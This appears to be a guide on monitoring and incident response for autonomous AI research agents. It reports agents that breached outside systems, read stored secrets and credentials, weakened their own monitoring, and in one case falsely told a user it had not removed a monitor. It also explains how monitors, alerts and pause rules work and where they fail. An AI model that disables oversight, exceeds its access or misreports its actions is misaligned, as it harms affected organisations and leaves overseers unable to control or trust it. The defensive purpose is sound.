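In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a new monitoring system in which small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more compute. The investigators read the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events.

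OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This depends on staff answering their pages, and OpenAI is working on automatic termination for cases where nobody responds. It eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

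On July 19, the second rule would have called for a pause at 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. But the responders would have had to know which runs to pause, and OpenAI connected the alert to the hacking test only later. The rule therefore depends on records that link alerts to runs.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The earlier monitors didn't run on these tests at all. The estimate is made in hindsight, since OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve detection of the same kinds of behavior, and a different incident would be a harder test. The June 27 alert reached the right staff but didn't stop anything, so the rule about pausing may matter more than the better detector.

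The system also depends partly on the model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's motives. OpenAI says monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it watches. At that rate, monitoring the protein-stability agent with a second model would add about $60 to its $300 cost.

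### Throttling, pausing, copying and killing

| Action | Effect | Best use | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | The run continues with less processor time or fewer requests | Overload of a machine or database | A harmful action may need very few resources |
| Pause | The run stops but keeps its memory and files | A serious alert that nobody has explained | Network connections may drop |
| Snapshot | The operator gets a copy of the disk and, if possible, the memory | Suspected tampering or escape | The copy may contain secrets |
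| Kill | All processes end | A runaway loop, or a confirmed breach after a snapshot | Unsaved work and evidence in memory disappear |

Pausing a run is the best first response to most serious alerts because it is the easiest to undo. If false alarms pause 4 of the research group's 40 runs for half an hour each, the group loses 2 of 960 hours of run time, or about 0.2%.

The operator has to pause both the model and the code it is running. If the harness only stops calling the model, a training script already running can continue for hours. If the host freezes only the virtual machine's processors, the GPU may still finish work that the script has already sent to it. With GPU passthrough, the host usually can't copy the GPU's memory into a snapshot, so training scripts should save regular checkpoints.

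### The order of steps

After a serious alert, the operator should take five steps:

1. **Cut the network.** This takes seconds, prevents further harm outside and leaves the evidence in place. The host can then pause the virtual machine.
2. **Revoke credentials.** The agent may have copied them to a machine that the operator doesn't control. In July, OpenAI's agents kept credentials in a stranger's account on an outside service. If the agent could have read a key that signs new credentials, the operator has to replace that key too.
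3. **Preserve evidence.** The operator takes a snapshot and saves the logs, the allowlist and the firewall rules in force at the time. Only then is it safe to kill the run.
4. **Check other runs.** The joined records make it possible to search every run for the same host, file, package or credential.
5. **Notify outsiders.** If another organization may be at risk, this should start as soon as the network is off, in parallel with the other steps.

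OpenAI stopped the tests first but did not block all outgoing traffic from the research sandboxes until the next day. Finding every affected run took longer. By July 23, staff had reported that all workloads of the model family were shut down, but on July 29 they found and stopped another version of the model.

### Late notice of the Medicare breach

OpenAI's search through older runs also turned up a breach in Australia. In June, a model had to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model gained non-public access to a website with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance program. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI says the model did not access individual patient records.

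The model first accessed the site on June 18, and OpenAI emailed the agency that runs it 84 days later, on September 10 (Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*). TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives August 11 as the date of discovery, which would mean the breach went unnoticed for 54 days and OpenAI knew about it for 30 days before telling the agency.

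ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Checking the facts before a public statement is reasonable, but the agency could have used its own logs to help check them, and could have replaced the exposed credentials a month earlier.

The email went to a public mailbox that staff read once a day, and the agency took another five days to inform the national cybersecurity authorities. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the government's own systems had also missed the breach, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters investigators would examine why. OpenAI has since apologized for its handling of the response.

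On September 16, OpenAI introduced a framework for publishing cases in which its models misbehave. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports targets of 6 business days for simple cases and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those that may require notifying a third party, have no fixed timetable. A flexible publication date is defensible, but the affected organization needs to know about the incident much sooner.

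A research group could commit to sending an initial message within 24 hours of the first credible evidence. The message can be short, but it should give the times, the address the traffic came from, what the agent appears to have accessed, which credentials to replace and the phone number of someone who will answer. The group should also confirm that a person has read it.

### Agents that weaken their own monitoring

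In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two agents doing routine programming work had weakened the systems that monitored them. Each agent considered whether to preserve the monitoring, then took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken it. One later told its user, falsely, that it had not removed the monitor. OpenAI has no satisfying explanation yet and is testing whether the models tend to avoid oversight or don't understand why it matters.

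Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that neither case received the severity rating that triggers an immediate page to OpenAI's security team, and neither run stopped automatically. OpenAI had also seen several agents launch new software with monitoring turned off, though the agents themselves were still monitored. OpenAI now has a reviewing model block attempts to disable monitoring, and plans to automatically terminate workloads that lack adequate monitoring.

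Monitoring that reads a model's reasoning is also becoming less reliable. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding of a "substantial decrease" in Astra's monitorability compared with earlier models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

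OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the drop could come from Astra being harder to monitor, although a monitor that also checks actions doesn't depend entirely on Astra's reasoning.

The agent therefore must not have permission to change these controls. An agent that can edit the monitoring code, the list of people who receive alerts or the settings for new jobs can switch off its own supervision, even by mistake. Telling the agent to leave the monitoring on is not enough, since the agent that removed its monitor and later denied it had been told this. The host should attach monitoring to everything the agent starts and block anything without it from running.

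### Alerts for the protein-stability agent

Unlike OpenAI, a small research group usually can't page staff at any hour, so the safer rule for the protein-stability agent is to pause it first and investigate in the morning. A small program on the host carries out the automatic actions below, so they still work if the harness crashes.

| Alert | Threshold | Automatic action | Owner and next step |
|---|---|---|---|
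| Requests refused by the proxy | 20 in an hour | Remind the agent to use `request_access` | Researcher reviews them in the morning |
| Traffic that tries to bypass the proxy | 10 different addresses or ports in a minute | Cut the network and pause | On-call member finds the cause |
| A forbidden destination answers the hourly test | Once | Cut the network and pause | Administrator repairs the firewall and reruns every test |
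| A secret key or a marker from a protected file appears in the agent's files or traffic | Once | Cut the network, pause and revoke the keys | On-call member takes a snapshot and checks the other runs |
| A protected file or a control changes without a recorded approval | Once | Cut the network and pause | Administrator finds out who or what changed it |
| The proxy, firewall or harness stops sending log entries | 2 minutes without its regular signal | Cut the network and pause | Administrator restores the log |
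| The monitoring model reports a serious concern | Once | Pause | On-call member reads the trace |
| Processes multiply | More than 50, after doubling in three successive readings | Freeze and kill the job | Researcher reads the script |
| GPU power stays high with no known job | 10 minutes | Pause | Researcher looks for leftover processes |
| No completed experiment | $30 or three hours, unless a training job is running | Message the agent; pause the second time | Researcher reviews the plan |
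| A database blocks the group or complains | Once | Remove that database from the allowlist | Researcher replies the same day |
| Signs of unauthorized access to another organization's system | Once | Cut the network and pause | Head of the group notifies the organization within 24 hours |

The second row is a version of the June 27 alert. The virtual machine may connect only to the proxy, so attempts to reach ten other destinations in a minute would be hard to explain as an accident. A single attempt doesn't justify stopping the run, because some libraries ignore proxy settings or look for a cloud metadata service by default.

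Anyone in the group may pause a run, but restarting it after its network access has been cut off should require approval from both the administrator and the researcher. The researcher wants the results and may be too quick to accept a harmless explanation. The administrator should approve the restart only after someone has written down the cause and fixed it, and every startup test has passed again. If nobody can find the cause, the group can start a new run from the last checked results on a clean virtual machine, and keep the old run paused or copied for further study.
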